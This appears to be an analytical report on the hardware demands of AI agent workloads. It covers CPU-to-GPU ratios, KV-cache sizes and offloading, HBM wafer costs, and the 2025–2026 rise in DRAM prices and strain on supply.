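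One account from outside the large cloud companies suggests that having one CPU per GPU is still uncommon. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, spoke to an executive at a US firm that builds systems with Intel chips. The executive said his business customers were not yet building data centers for the kind of agents that need that ratio, although he expected them to need more CPUs as they ran more models on their own premises. He is a single anonymous source whose customers are much smaller than the companies that buy most AI hardware, but because he sells Intel systems, he had reason to report stronger demand for CPUs.

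### The missing count

None of these claims includes a count of the CPUs that companies have installed for AI. Chip manufacturers may not be able to provide one. TSMC, which makes chips for AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon and many others, leaves CPUs out of its AI revenue because it can't tell whether a given CPU will end up in a PC or an AI data center. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained this on the April 16 earnings call, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip production cover only accelerators.

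Sales of server CPUs are a poor measure of the CPU capacity added for agents, because many of the new chips replace old ones. Cloud companies are retiring millions of servers from the early 2020s, and Wong and Patel write that one new CPU can do the work of ten or more old ones. Each replacement counts as a sale but adds no capacity for agents. Replacements also distort the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. Suppose a data center has 1,000 GPUs and 1,000 old CPUs, and the operator replaces the CPUs with 100 new ones that do the same work. The ratio falls from 1:1 to 1:10, although agents have as much CPU capacity as before.

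Large contracts are better evidence that buyers want CPUs for agents. In April 2026, Meta agreed to use tens of millions of Graviton5 cores in Amazon's data centers for at least three years for CPU-heavy agent work. Twenty million cores would be about 104,000 chips. But Meta gets its GPUs through many other contracts, and the announcement doesn't include the number of GPUs these CPUs will support, so we can't calculate a CPU-to-GPU ratio from it.

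Even an operator with complete records would have to decide which CPUs to count, because the same server may run an online shop during the day and agents' sandboxes at night. A useful count would list host CPUs and CPU servers separately, give the number of cores and watts for each, and record how much of the time the CPU servers ran AI workloads. Operators could collect most of this from their own inventories and scheduling software, but publishing it would show competitors their capacity in detail.

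## Why each accelerator needs more memory

CPUs come with their own DRAM, so a data center that adds CPUs per GPU also adds memory per GPU. The GPUs also need more memory, and how much depends on whether the cluster is training or serving a model.

### What fills memory in training

A training cluster has to hold:

- the weights, usually as 16-bit numbers of 2 bytes each
- the gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error, at another 2 bytes per weight
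- the optimizer state, which the training program uses to turn gradients into updates (with the common optimizer Adam, this is two running averages and a more precise copy of each weight, or 12 bytes)
- the activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer

Training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting activations. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights, so training it takes 1.1 TB, or almost all the HBM of four Rubin GPUs. Before any users arrive, a server running the model needs only the weights, which take 140 GB.

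Activations take more memory as the amount of text in a batch grows. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and the input to each is a list of 8,192 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, keeping only these inputs takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB per token, or 11 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. Developers often keep only some of the activations and recompute the rest when they need them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its spring 2026 models, describes this kind of recomputation and the use of ZeRO, which divides the data that training stores for each weight among the GPUs so that they don't all hold a full copy.

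The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights. At 16 bytes each, they would take 26 TB, but if 2,000 GPUs share them equally, each holds only 13 GB, so large training clusters have room for the weights and optimizer state. DeepSeek used a different optimizer, Muon, which needs somewhat less memory. In reinforcement learning, however, the GPUs that generate attempts do the same work as a serving system, so they need the same caches.

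### The KV cache, token by token

When a language model reads a token, each layer calculates a key and a value for it. Later tokens use the keys to find the earlier tokens that matter to them, and the values to take information from those tokens. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads. The memory per token is therefore

```
2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number
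```

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits, this gives

```
2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token
```

or about 0.33 MB. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 43 GB. A Rubin GPU that holds all the weights has 148 GB left, enough for three such contexts.

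Llama's design already reduces the size of this cache. The model has 64 heads that search through earlier tokens, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would be eight times as large, and a single full context would take 344 GB.

DeepSeek has shrunk the cache much further in the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.12 GB for 131,072 tokens and 0.89 GB for a million. The formula above doesn't apply directly because the model stores one compressed entry for several tokens, many layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer, and most of the numbers are stored in only 4 bits. Each layer also keeps a detailed cache of the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the length of the text.

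Many models fall between these two in memory use. Kimi-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs about 3.8 GB for 100,000 tokens, according to *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake*, a May 2026 post by Qiao, Le and colleagues on the vLLM website. The table compares the models' memory use for one session of 100,000 tokens and for 32 such sessions, the number of agents per GPU in the earlier example.

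| Model | Cache per token | One session | 32 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit cache | 328 KB | 33 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Kimi-2.5, 8-bit cache | 38 KB | 3.8 GB | 122 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | 2.8 GB |

### Why agents need so much cache

Since an agent resends its whole history at every turn, its input is much longer than its output. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of the same name that replays coding sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis. The median request has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The vLLM developers, who tested their software on the benchmark, report that the median session has 43 turns and that more than 96% of the input is text the GPU has already processed. Without a cache, the GPU would process about 25 times as much input.

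These sessions are probably longer than average, because they come from one firm whose employees use agents heavily and each published session has at least 20 requests, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. But Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded OpenAI's Codex agent on 610 software tasks. The median task took 33 turns, during which the context grew from 12,000 to 80,000 tokens, and 94.2% of the input was reusable.

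Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, write that coding agents' contexts can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes pass a million. They calculate that with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, most kinds of agent would need more memory per request than one B200 GPU has. They argue that adding GPUs for their HBM is wasteful because the GPUs would spend most of their time reading the cache and little calculating.

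In the AgentX sessions, agents paused between turns, usually to wait for a tool. The median pause was 3.84 seconds, and about one in ten lasted more than a minute. The GPU doesn't use a session's cache during a pause but will need it again soon. In the earlier example, 12 of 32 agents were waiting for tools at any time. With Llama 3.1 70B and 100,000 tokens each, those 12 idle caches alone would take 393 GB, more than all the HBM on a Rubin GPU.

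An agent can start subagents to work on parts of a task, and these make demand for memory uneven. Subagents appear in 44% of the AgentX sessions, usually several at a time, and their caches can push the main agent's cache out of HBM.

### From HBM to shared storage

Serving systems therefore move caches to larger and slower kinds of memory, which engineers call offloading. In a typical system, this happens as follows:

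1. While the model works on a request, its cache is in HBM. The serving program also copies each finished block of the cache to host memory.
2. When the agent runs a tool, its cache stays in HBM until another session needs the space. The program then deletes the HBM copy and keeps the one in host memory.
3. If host memory fills up, the program moves older blocks to solid-state drives or deletes them.
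4. When the tool's result arrives, the program divides the new prompt into blocks and checks which of them it has already stored. It loads those blocks into HBM, and the GPU processes only the rest.

The fourth step fails if the next request goes to a different server. Remote pools solve this by combining the host memory and drives of many servers. With one such system, Mooncake, a GPU can load a cache that a different server wrote, as SemiAnalysis' *Mooncake Store* explains. According to the vLLM developers, operators can also add the memory of CPU-only servers to the pool, so those servers can store caches for GPUs as well as run tools.

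Because of the copying in the first step, a server's host memory would mostly hold duplicates if it were only as large as the part of HBM used for caches. Quilici and colleagues therefore recommend 1.5 to 3 times that size. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack can have 2.6 times as much host memory as HBM. The ratio to the HBM available for caches is higher because the model's weights take up some of the HBM.

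### When fetching beats recomputing

Fetching a cache saves time if

```
cache size / bandwidth < time to recompute the cache
```

Suppose a user resumes a session with Llama 3.1 70B that already contains 100,000 tokens of text. The cache for that text takes 32.8 GB. To recompute it, the GPU must do one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Comparing the tokens with each other adds about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. If the GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, recomputing the cache takes 27 seconds.

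The fetching times are based on two bandwidths that AMD (2026) measured on its MI355X GPU servers, NVIDIA's one-way bandwidth rating for Vera Rubin, and an assumed bandwidth for the drive.

| Where the cache comes from | Bandwidth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory, Vera Rubin | 900 GB/s | 0.04 s |
| Host memory, AMD server | 51 GB/s | 0.64 s |
| Another server's memory | 42 GB/s | 0.78 s |
| One solid-state drive | 10 GB/s | 3.3 s |
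| Recomputing | | 27 s |

Data from another server or a drive usually passes through host memory before it reaches the GPU. If the transfer into host memory overlaps with the transfer to the GPU, the slower one determines the total time.

Recomputing takes longer than fetching in every row. The break-even bandwidth in this example is 32.8 GB / 27 s, or about 1.2 GB/s. With short texts, fixed delays such as looking up the blocks make up a larger share of the time, so fetching may not be worthwhile. Quilici and colleagues report a smaller difference in a test of AMD's serving software, where a 32,000-token cache took 0.32 seconds to load from host memory and about 2.5 seconds to recompute.

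The rule applies to one request at a time. With many requests, the link can become the bottleneck. In the earlier example, a GPU completed four model calls per second. If each call had to fetch 32.8 GB, the GPU would need 131 GB/s, more than twice what AMD measured between host memory and the GPU. With Kimi-2.5's smaller cache, it would need only 15 GB/s.

*DualPath* (2026) addresses this limit for caches loaded from storage. Many operators use some servers to read prompts and others to generate answers. Normally only the servers that read prompts load caches, so their links become overloaded. DualPath also loads caches through the servers that generate answers, which raised throughput by an average factor of 1.96 in tests of online serving.

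A GPU may also sit idle while a cache loads. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answering a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document. Loading the document's 33 GB cache takes about 500 milliseconds, 39 times as long as processing the question. But at the example's assumed calculation speed, recomputing the cache would take at least 26 seconds, so the operator is still better off loading it.

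The operator can avoid most of the idle time by running other requests or by loading the cache before the session needs it. AMD's software tries to load caches early. The link in AMD's server could move almost 200 GB during the median AgentX pause of 3.84 seconds.

### Measured gains from offloading

Qiao and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They ran Kimi-2.5 on 12 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, four for reading prompts and eight for generating answers, and replayed the recorded Codex sessions. Adding Mooncake's shared cache multiplied throughput by 3.8 and cut the median time to first token by a factor of 46. The hit rate, the share of input tokens found in the cache, rose from 1.7% to 92.2%.

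The baseline system reused almost nothing except the standard instructions at the beginning of each prompt. The shared cache cut the input the GPUs had to process to about a thirteenth, but throughput rose less than thirteenfold because the GPUs still had to generate the answers. An operator who already reuses caches within each server would gain less. AMD found that a shared pool combined with early loading raised throughput by only 7.7% when the hit rate stayed about the same, although the slowest 1% of first tokens arrived up to 3.2 times sooner. AMD was testing its own hardware and software, and Qiao and colleagues were presenting a new feature of vLLM.

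In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues increased the number of GPUs from 12 to 60 and sent successive turns of a session to different servers. The hit rate stayed above 95%, and throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. This test used artificial sessions modeled on the recorded ones.

AgentX tests many kinds of hardware under the same rules. Each run lasts an hour after a warm-up, and most servers are allowed at most 3 TB of host memory for caches. The benchmark doesn't test solid-state drives yet. One comparison used DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 and B200 GPUs, which differ mainly in the amount of HBM.

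| | B300 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sessions | 384 | 196 |
| Cache that fits in HBM | 43 million tokens | 22 million tokens |
| Input found in HBM | 91% | 73% |
| Input found in host memory | 1.4% | almost 20% |

The total hit rate was about the same on the B200 and the B300, so host memory made up for the B200's smaller HBM, though with about half as many sessions on the B200. A B300 has 50% more HBM than a B200 but held about twice as much cache, because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both. If eight B200s have 1.5 TB of HBM and the weights take 0.8 TB, 0.7 TB is left for caches. Eight B300s have 2.3 TB, which leaves 1.5 TB.

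Quilici and colleagues report that offloading DeepSeek V4's mixed caches to host memory in vLLM raised throughput by 81.7% compared with recomputing whatever no longer fit in HBM, and cut the average request time by 46.6%.

Offloading to host memory didn't help on every system. For the model MiniMax M3, the best NVIDIA results with more than 20 simultaneous sessions all used offloading, but none of the best AMD results did. Quilici and colleagues attribute this to inefficient copying between GPU and host memory in AMD's version of vLLM. On older H200 GPUs, relying on host memory for many sessions made waits unreasonably long.

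Moving caches between GPUs can also reduce throughput. The vLLM developers tried sending sessions to the least busy GPUs, but throughput was higher when each session stayed on the same GPU. Incoming caches take up HBM before the GPU can use them, which leaves less room for other sessions.

### The DRAM in CPU servers

CPU servers need DRAM for their own programs even if they store no KV caches. According to TrendForce, NVIDIA's rack of 256 Vera CPUs holds 400 TB of memory, or about 1.6 TB per CPU. Arm's racks have about 3 TB per CPU.

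The next table converts NVIDIA's figure into DRAM per GPU for two assumed ratios, counting only the CPUs in CPU servers. The last column adds the memory of a fully equipped Vera Rubin rack, which has 0.29 TB of HBM and up to 0.75 TB of host memory per GPU.

| CPUs in CPU servers | Their DRAM per GPU | All memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 TB |
| One for every four GPUs | 0.39 TB | 1.43 TB |
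| One for every GPU | 1.56 TB | 2.60 TB |

If clusters added one CPU per GPU, the CPU servers would hold more memory than the GPU racks. If the 1:1 ratio instead includes host CPUs, the CPU servers would add only 0.78 TB per GPU. These totals combine different kinds of DRAM, and a gigabyte of HBM takes more factory capacity to make than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

Operators may not need this much memory. The Vera rack has almost 18 GB per core, while DeepSeek's sandbox servers have about 8 GB. At DeepSeek's ratio, an 88-core Vera would need 0.73 TB, so one CPU per GPU would add less than half of the 1.56 TB in the table. Better memory sharing could reduce this further if sandboxes use as little of their reserved memory as Amazon's do.

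### Smaller caches against longer contexts

Developers have found several ways to reduce the memory that caches need, including quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. A 4-bit cache takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. Zhao and Liu expect little further saving from this method, since even 2-bit numbers would only halve the size again.

Compressed attention has saved more. DeepSeek reports that its newest model needs 437 times less cache per token than its first, DeepSeek-V1. If moving from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four, the remaining factor of about 110 comes from the model's design. DeepSeek says, based on its own evaluation, that the 4-bit cache reduced the model's performance only marginally.

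Some models, such as Qwen3.5, replace part of their attention with layers whose memory doesn't grow with the context. But a serving program can't rebuild this memory from a few recent tokens, so it has to save snapshots to continue from an earlier point in the session.

Eviction means deleting cached data that a system probably won't need again. Choosing better what to delete can increase reuse without adding memory. AMD's serving software had a hit rate of 5.6% on an AgentX test because it deleted small pieces of cache without which the rest was unusable. Keeping those pieces raised the hit rate to 96.45%. LMCache, a caching program, cut the storage per token for DeepSeek V4 almost twentyfold by saving only the useful parts. An operator with many cache misses may therefore need better software rather than more DRAM.

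In DeepSeek's models, these savings have slightly outpaced the growth in context length. DeepSeek-V1 could handle 4,096 tokens, and each took about 389 KB, so a full context took 1.6 GB. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handles about a million tokens, 256 times as many, but a full context takes only 0.9 GB.

Other developers haven't compressed their caches as much. Kimi-2.5's cache still takes about 43 times as much memory per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, enough that long agent sessions can still fill a GPU's HBM. Leading American labs don't publish how much cache their models need.

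Operators may also use the savings to keep more sessions or to store them for longer. Total cache memory is

```
bytes per token × tokens per session × sessions kept
```

so a fourfold reduction in bytes per token saves nothing if the operator keeps four times as many sessions of the same length. The GPUs would still serve more users with the same memory.

Larger models can use up the savings too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, and its successor V4.1-Flash has 552 billion in its main part. If both store their weights in 4 bits, the newer model needs 134 GB more memory for weights. Its cache is about 2.7 KB smaller per token, so it saves memory overall only if the system holds at least about 50 million tokens of context at once. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Quilici and colleagues note that these alone don't fit on one B200 server.

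None of these techniques reduces the memory that sandboxes need. DeepSeek's platform has about 0.66 GB of server memory for each sandbox, or 21 GB for 32 agents. The main caches of those 32 agents would take less than 3 GB with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 100,000 tokens per session.

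## The supply of memory chips

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both HBM and the ordinary DRAM that CPUs use, and both are made from the same kind of wafer. When its factories are full, a company that makes more HBM has to make less ordinary DRAM for servers, laptops and phones.

### Why HBM takes more silicon

A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard DRAM in servers and PCs, according to the semiconductor research firm TechInsights (2026). Micron puts the ratio at more than three, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the ratio rises with each generation of HBM.

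One reason is that HBM dies are larger for the same capacity. They need room for vertical connections through the silicon and for a very wide interface, which has 2,048 data lines per stack in HBM4. Makers also lose more of the dies. A stack has several layers of DRAM, often 8 or 12, on top of a base die, and a single faulty layer can ruin it. If each layer works in the finished stack with probability *q*, and faults are independent, the share of good stacks with *n* layers is

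```
q^n
```

At 99% per layer, 89% of 12-layer stacks work. At 98%, only 78% do.

Memory makers keep their yields secret, but a hypothetical example shows how the losses combine. Suppose an HBM die takes twice as much area per gigabyte as an ordinary DRAM die, and the share of good dies on a wafer is 75% of the share for ordinary DRAM. If the stacking yield is 99% for each of 12 layers, about 89% of stacks work, and HBM takes 2 / (0.75 × 0.89) = 3.0 times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If the yield per layer is 98%, HBM takes 3.4 times as much.

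Manufacturers also lose some HBM later, when they join the memory to the processor. If this step fails, they have to discard both. Epoch AI assumes it fails for 1% to 5% of accelerators made with the more mature packaging method, and somewhat more often with the newer one.

Buyers accept all this because HBM is so fast. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote *CPUs are Back*, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that one HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimeters of a chip's edge and moves about 2.5 TB/s. DDR5 along the same stretch would move 64 to 128 GB/s, which is 20 to 40 times less. The same wafers could give a GPU more memory if they were made into ordinary DRAM, but the GPU would spend much of its time waiting for data.

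Chip designers can still put less HBM on each GPU. NVIDIA is reportedly considering 8-layer HBM stacks instead of 12-layer ones for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, according to *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, an IT之家 news report on TrendForce's research. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more GPUs. In 2027, each gigabyte would probably cost 10% to 20% more, because every stack needs a base die regardless of its number of layers.

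### How many wafers one GPU needs

We can compare a Rubin GPU's HBM with its share of the rack's host memory by converting the HBM into the amount of ordinary DRAM that the same wafers could yield. The last column of the table assumes that one wafer yields a round 3 TB of working ordinary DRAM and that host memory uses as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5.

| Memory per Rubin GPU | Capacity | Ordinary-DRAM equivalent | Wafers |
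|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, at three times the wafer | 288 GB | 864 GB | 0.29 |
| HBM, at four times the wafer | 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 0.38 |
| Host memory, fully equipped | 750 GB | 750 GB | 0.25 |
| CPU servers, one CPU for every four GPUs | 390 GB | 390 GB | 0.13 |
| CPU servers, one CPU for every GPU | 1,560 GB | 1,560 GB | 0.52 |

In a fully equipped rack, host memory takes 65% to 87% as much silicon as the HBM, whatever we assume about wafer capacity. Estimates of AI's DRAM demand that count only HBM therefore leave out a large part of it. The rows for CPU servers assume as much memory per CPU as in NVIDIA's Vera racks. With one CPU per GPU, the memory in those servers would take more silicon than the HBM.

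A common estimate of DRAM demand, about 170,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin GPUs, comes from the same interview with Patel. He did not give a calculation or say whether the number includes host memory. NVIDIA's design has 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Under the table's assumptions, their HBM takes 115,000 to 154,000 wafers, and full host memory takes another 100,000. Patel's estimate is between the HBM figure and the total. It would fit racks with a little over half of their maximum host memory if HBM takes three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. The estimate is plausible, but it could easily be off by a third, and it probably leaves out most CPU servers.

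In 2025, OpenAI reportedly reached agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, or roughly 40% of the world's output, according to CSIS. At that share, world output would be about 27 million wafers a year, and a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs would use 0.6% of it.

The figure of 900,000 wafers is a poor guide to what OpenAI buys now. At Patel's rate, they would supply 64 gigawatts a year, more than the 52 gigawatts a year that, according to Patel, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wants by the end of the decade. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said only that OpenAI was "seeking to order" that many wafers.

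### What chip designers spend on HBM

Epoch AI has estimated the cost of the components in AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. The ranges in the table show each component's share when its cost is at the low or high end of its estimate and the other costs stay at their medians.

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
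| Processor dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Allowing for errors in all the cost estimates at once widens the ranges for HBM's share to 42–62% at the start of the period and 54–73% at the end. These ranges overlap, but the share could have stayed level only if the estimates were wrong in opposite directions at the start and the end.

Spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while spending on all components rose from $22.0 billion to $52.1 billion. To estimate HBM spending, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the amount of HBM in each and the price per gigabyte, then adds an allowance for failed packages. It dates most of this HBM to the quarter before the chip's sale, because assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Companies don't publish sales for every chip, so Epoch AI infers many of the quantities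 from revenue and inventories. Its estimate of NVIDIA's share of the 2025 HBM market, 69%, is close to TrendForce's figure of 68%.

The four designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM in 2024 and 90% in 2025, including 97% in the last quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the component in shortest supply until early 2025. HBM then took its place as packaging capacity grew and newer chips used more memory. NVIDIA's B300, for example, has 288 GB of HBM, while the older H200 has 141 GB. US export controls also cut off Chinese buyers, which left more HBM for the four American companies.

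The total HBM bandwidth of all AI chips shipped is growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 per year, according to another Epoch AI estimate that also covers Huawei. The researchers multiplied shipments by each chip's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so they modeled the mix from public statements. The narrow range comes from testing different chip versions, and the true uncertainty is probably larger. The count also includes chips that buyers haven't installed yet.

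The memory bandwidth shipped in GPUs can grow much faster than the demand for wafers, because bandwidth can rise without any increase in capacity. A Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B300 but the same 288 GB of memory.

### DRAM prices since 2025

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. Traders sell smaller amounts for immediate delivery on the spot market, where prices move faster. Shoppers pay retail prices, which include the margins of module makers and stores.

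According to TechPowerUp, TrendForce expected in late 2024 that contract prices would fall, partly because Chinese makers were adding capacity. A year later, prices were rising fast. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) attributes the rise to cloud companies, which had begun buying memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers.

The table combines TrendForce's figures for contract prices and total DRAM industry revenue. The first two forecasts come from TrendForce (2025) and I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The increases for the second and third quarters of 2026 are rounded figures from IT之家's report, which doesn't specify the type of DRAM.

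| Quarter | Contract price, ordinary DRAM | Contract price including HBM | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% (forecast) | +50–55% (forecast) | $53.6 billion (+29%) |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (forecast) | +80–85% (forecast) | about $97 billion (+81%) |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | | $154.7 billion (+60%) |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | | $192.6 billion (+24.5%) |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | +15–20% (forecast) | |

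The second-quarter revenue comes from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and the first-quarter revenue is calculated from the growth rate in that article. The last two rows come from 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese report from December 1.

The quarterly increases in contract prices compound to about a sevenfold rise between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose only 4.7-fold, so the average price can't have risen more than that unless makers shipped fewer bits. The quarterly increases probably apply to newly negotiated contracts. Nearly half of all purchases are now under long-term agreements with a price cap, 聯合新聞網 reports, and those buyers pay less.

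TrendForce forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter, according to 证券时报's *集邦咨询：预估第三季Server DRAM合约价将季增13%—18%*. Memory makers had asked for increases of more than 30% for server memory modules, according to industry sources cited in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026).

HBM prices have moved differently. S&P Global (2025) gives an average HBM price of $1.49 "per unit", almost four times the price of ordinary DRAM. If the unit is a gigabit, HBM cost about $12 per gigabyte and ordinary DRAM about $3. The DRAM estimate fits Patel's account in March 2026 that ordinary DRAM had once cost $3 to $4 per gigabyte. He said it now cost about $12, which would mean that ordinary DRAM had become as expensive as HBM was a year or so earlier.

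In TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026), an article from January, the firm wrote that HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. It expected the gap to shrink to one to two times by the end of 2026. We can work out how much a maker earns from a wafer of HBM relative to a wafer of ordinary DRAM:

```
relative revenue per wafer = price ratio / wafer ratio
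```

If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, a wafer of HBM brings in 50% more revenue than a wafer of DDR5 when HBM's price per gigabyte is 4.5 times as high. When the price is only twice as high, it brings in a third less. Makers then have a reason to produce less HBM unless its price rises, and the same article reports that some were already moving capacity to DDR5.

Ordinary DRAM may still bring in more revenue than HBM for the same amount of silicon in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The brokerage GF Securities expects ordinary DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. HBM would then cost 1.5 to 2.8 times as much per gigabyte,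 which is not quite enough to make up for the additional silicon it needs. Makers may keep producing HBM anyway because of long-term contracts with GPU designers.

Retail memory prices were still rising in late November 2026. A 32 GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the United States, or $21 per gigabyte, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

### Buyers who get less memory

Cloud companies have kept buying at these prices, although TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory takes 47% of their capital spending this year. Makers of cheap consumer devices can't do the same. In *Memory Wall Bottleneck*, TrendForce expected phone makers to go back to 4 GB of memory in low-end models. It repeatedly cut its forecasts for 2026 as prices rose:

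| Product | First forecast for 2026 | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | +0.1% | −7% |
| Laptops | +1.7% | −5.4% |
| Game consoles | −3.5% | −4.4% |

Patel expected a much steeper fall in phone sales, from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. He based this partly on reports that the Chinese brands Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of cheap and mid-range phones. Those phones have low margins, and their makers rarely have long-term memory contracts. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory would cost Apple roughly $100 more to make because of DRAM alone, but Apple can pass this on to customers more easily. Halving the number of phones would free less than half of the memory that phones use, because the most expensive phones, which have the most memory, would keep selling.

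PC makers fared better in 2026, when memory makers delivered the amounts in their contracts, according to Financiarul's *Serverele AI împing în sus prețurile memoriilor*, a Romanian report on TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast. But PC makers have been stocking up because they expect smaller deliveries in 2027. Memory makers are also phasing out GDDR6, an older graphics memory, and switching some of their capacity for newer graphics memory to server DRAM.

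The carmakers, telecom companies and medical-device makers that asked the US government for help in June use far less memory per product, but they can't sell a product that lacks a chip. Even some server buyers now choose smaller memory modules to stay within their budgets, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

Estimates of the share of memory that goes to data centers differ widely. CSIS cites a projection that they will take roughly 70% of world output in 2026, while Patel said in March that consumer devices still made up more than half of demand. Part of the difference may come from the units, because HBM makes up a larger share of wafers and revenue than of gigabytes. Neither source specifies which measure it uses.

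### Why new supply takes years

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the DRAM market, with 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 87%, down from the almost 92% that heise online's *Memory* reported for a year earlier. Much of the rest probably went to the Chinese maker CXMT, which now earns more from servers than from phones, according to TrendForce. Small Taiwanese makers have also grown by selling older types of DRAM that the big three no longer make enough of.

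The market has so few companies because many DRAM makers went bankrupt. Chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so a company had to keep cutting its cost per bit to stay competitive. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* describes how companies that fell behind sold less, could not afford the next manufacturing process and fell further behind. The survivors also have a more recent reason for caution. According to Patel, they lost money on memory in 2023 and built no new factories over the following years.

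Patel doesn't expect new memory factories to make a meaningful difference to supply until late 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis began arguing in 2024 that longer contexts would require more memory. Patel estimates that prices took about a year to reflect this, and that memory makers took another three to six months to start building factories, which take about two years to complete. Each factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS.

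Patel considers clean rooms the main limit for 2026 and 2027. Chips are made in these almost dust-free halls, and without more of them, chipmakers have nowhere to put additional machines. By 2028 or 2029, he expects the main limit to be ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on both processors and DRAM. ASML can make about 70 of its most advanced model a year and may reach just over 100 by 2030.

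Makers can't easily convert other factories to DRAM, because processors, flash memory and DRAM require different mixes of machines. Micron has nevertheless bought a factory in Taiwan that made less advanced chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to increase output at their existing sites. A newer manufacturing process puts more bits on each wafer, but it requires new machines and changes to the production line. TrendForce expects the number of bits produced to grow noticeably every year from 2026 to 2028, largely because of such upgrades and new capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*.

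Besides the limited supply of finished wafers, there are shortages of components, packaging and testing for server memory modules, according to Financiarul. Micron is increasing the volume of its new HBM4 about twice as fast as it did for the previous generation, according to S&P Global, but customers had already reserved all of its 2026 HBM output by the end of 2025.

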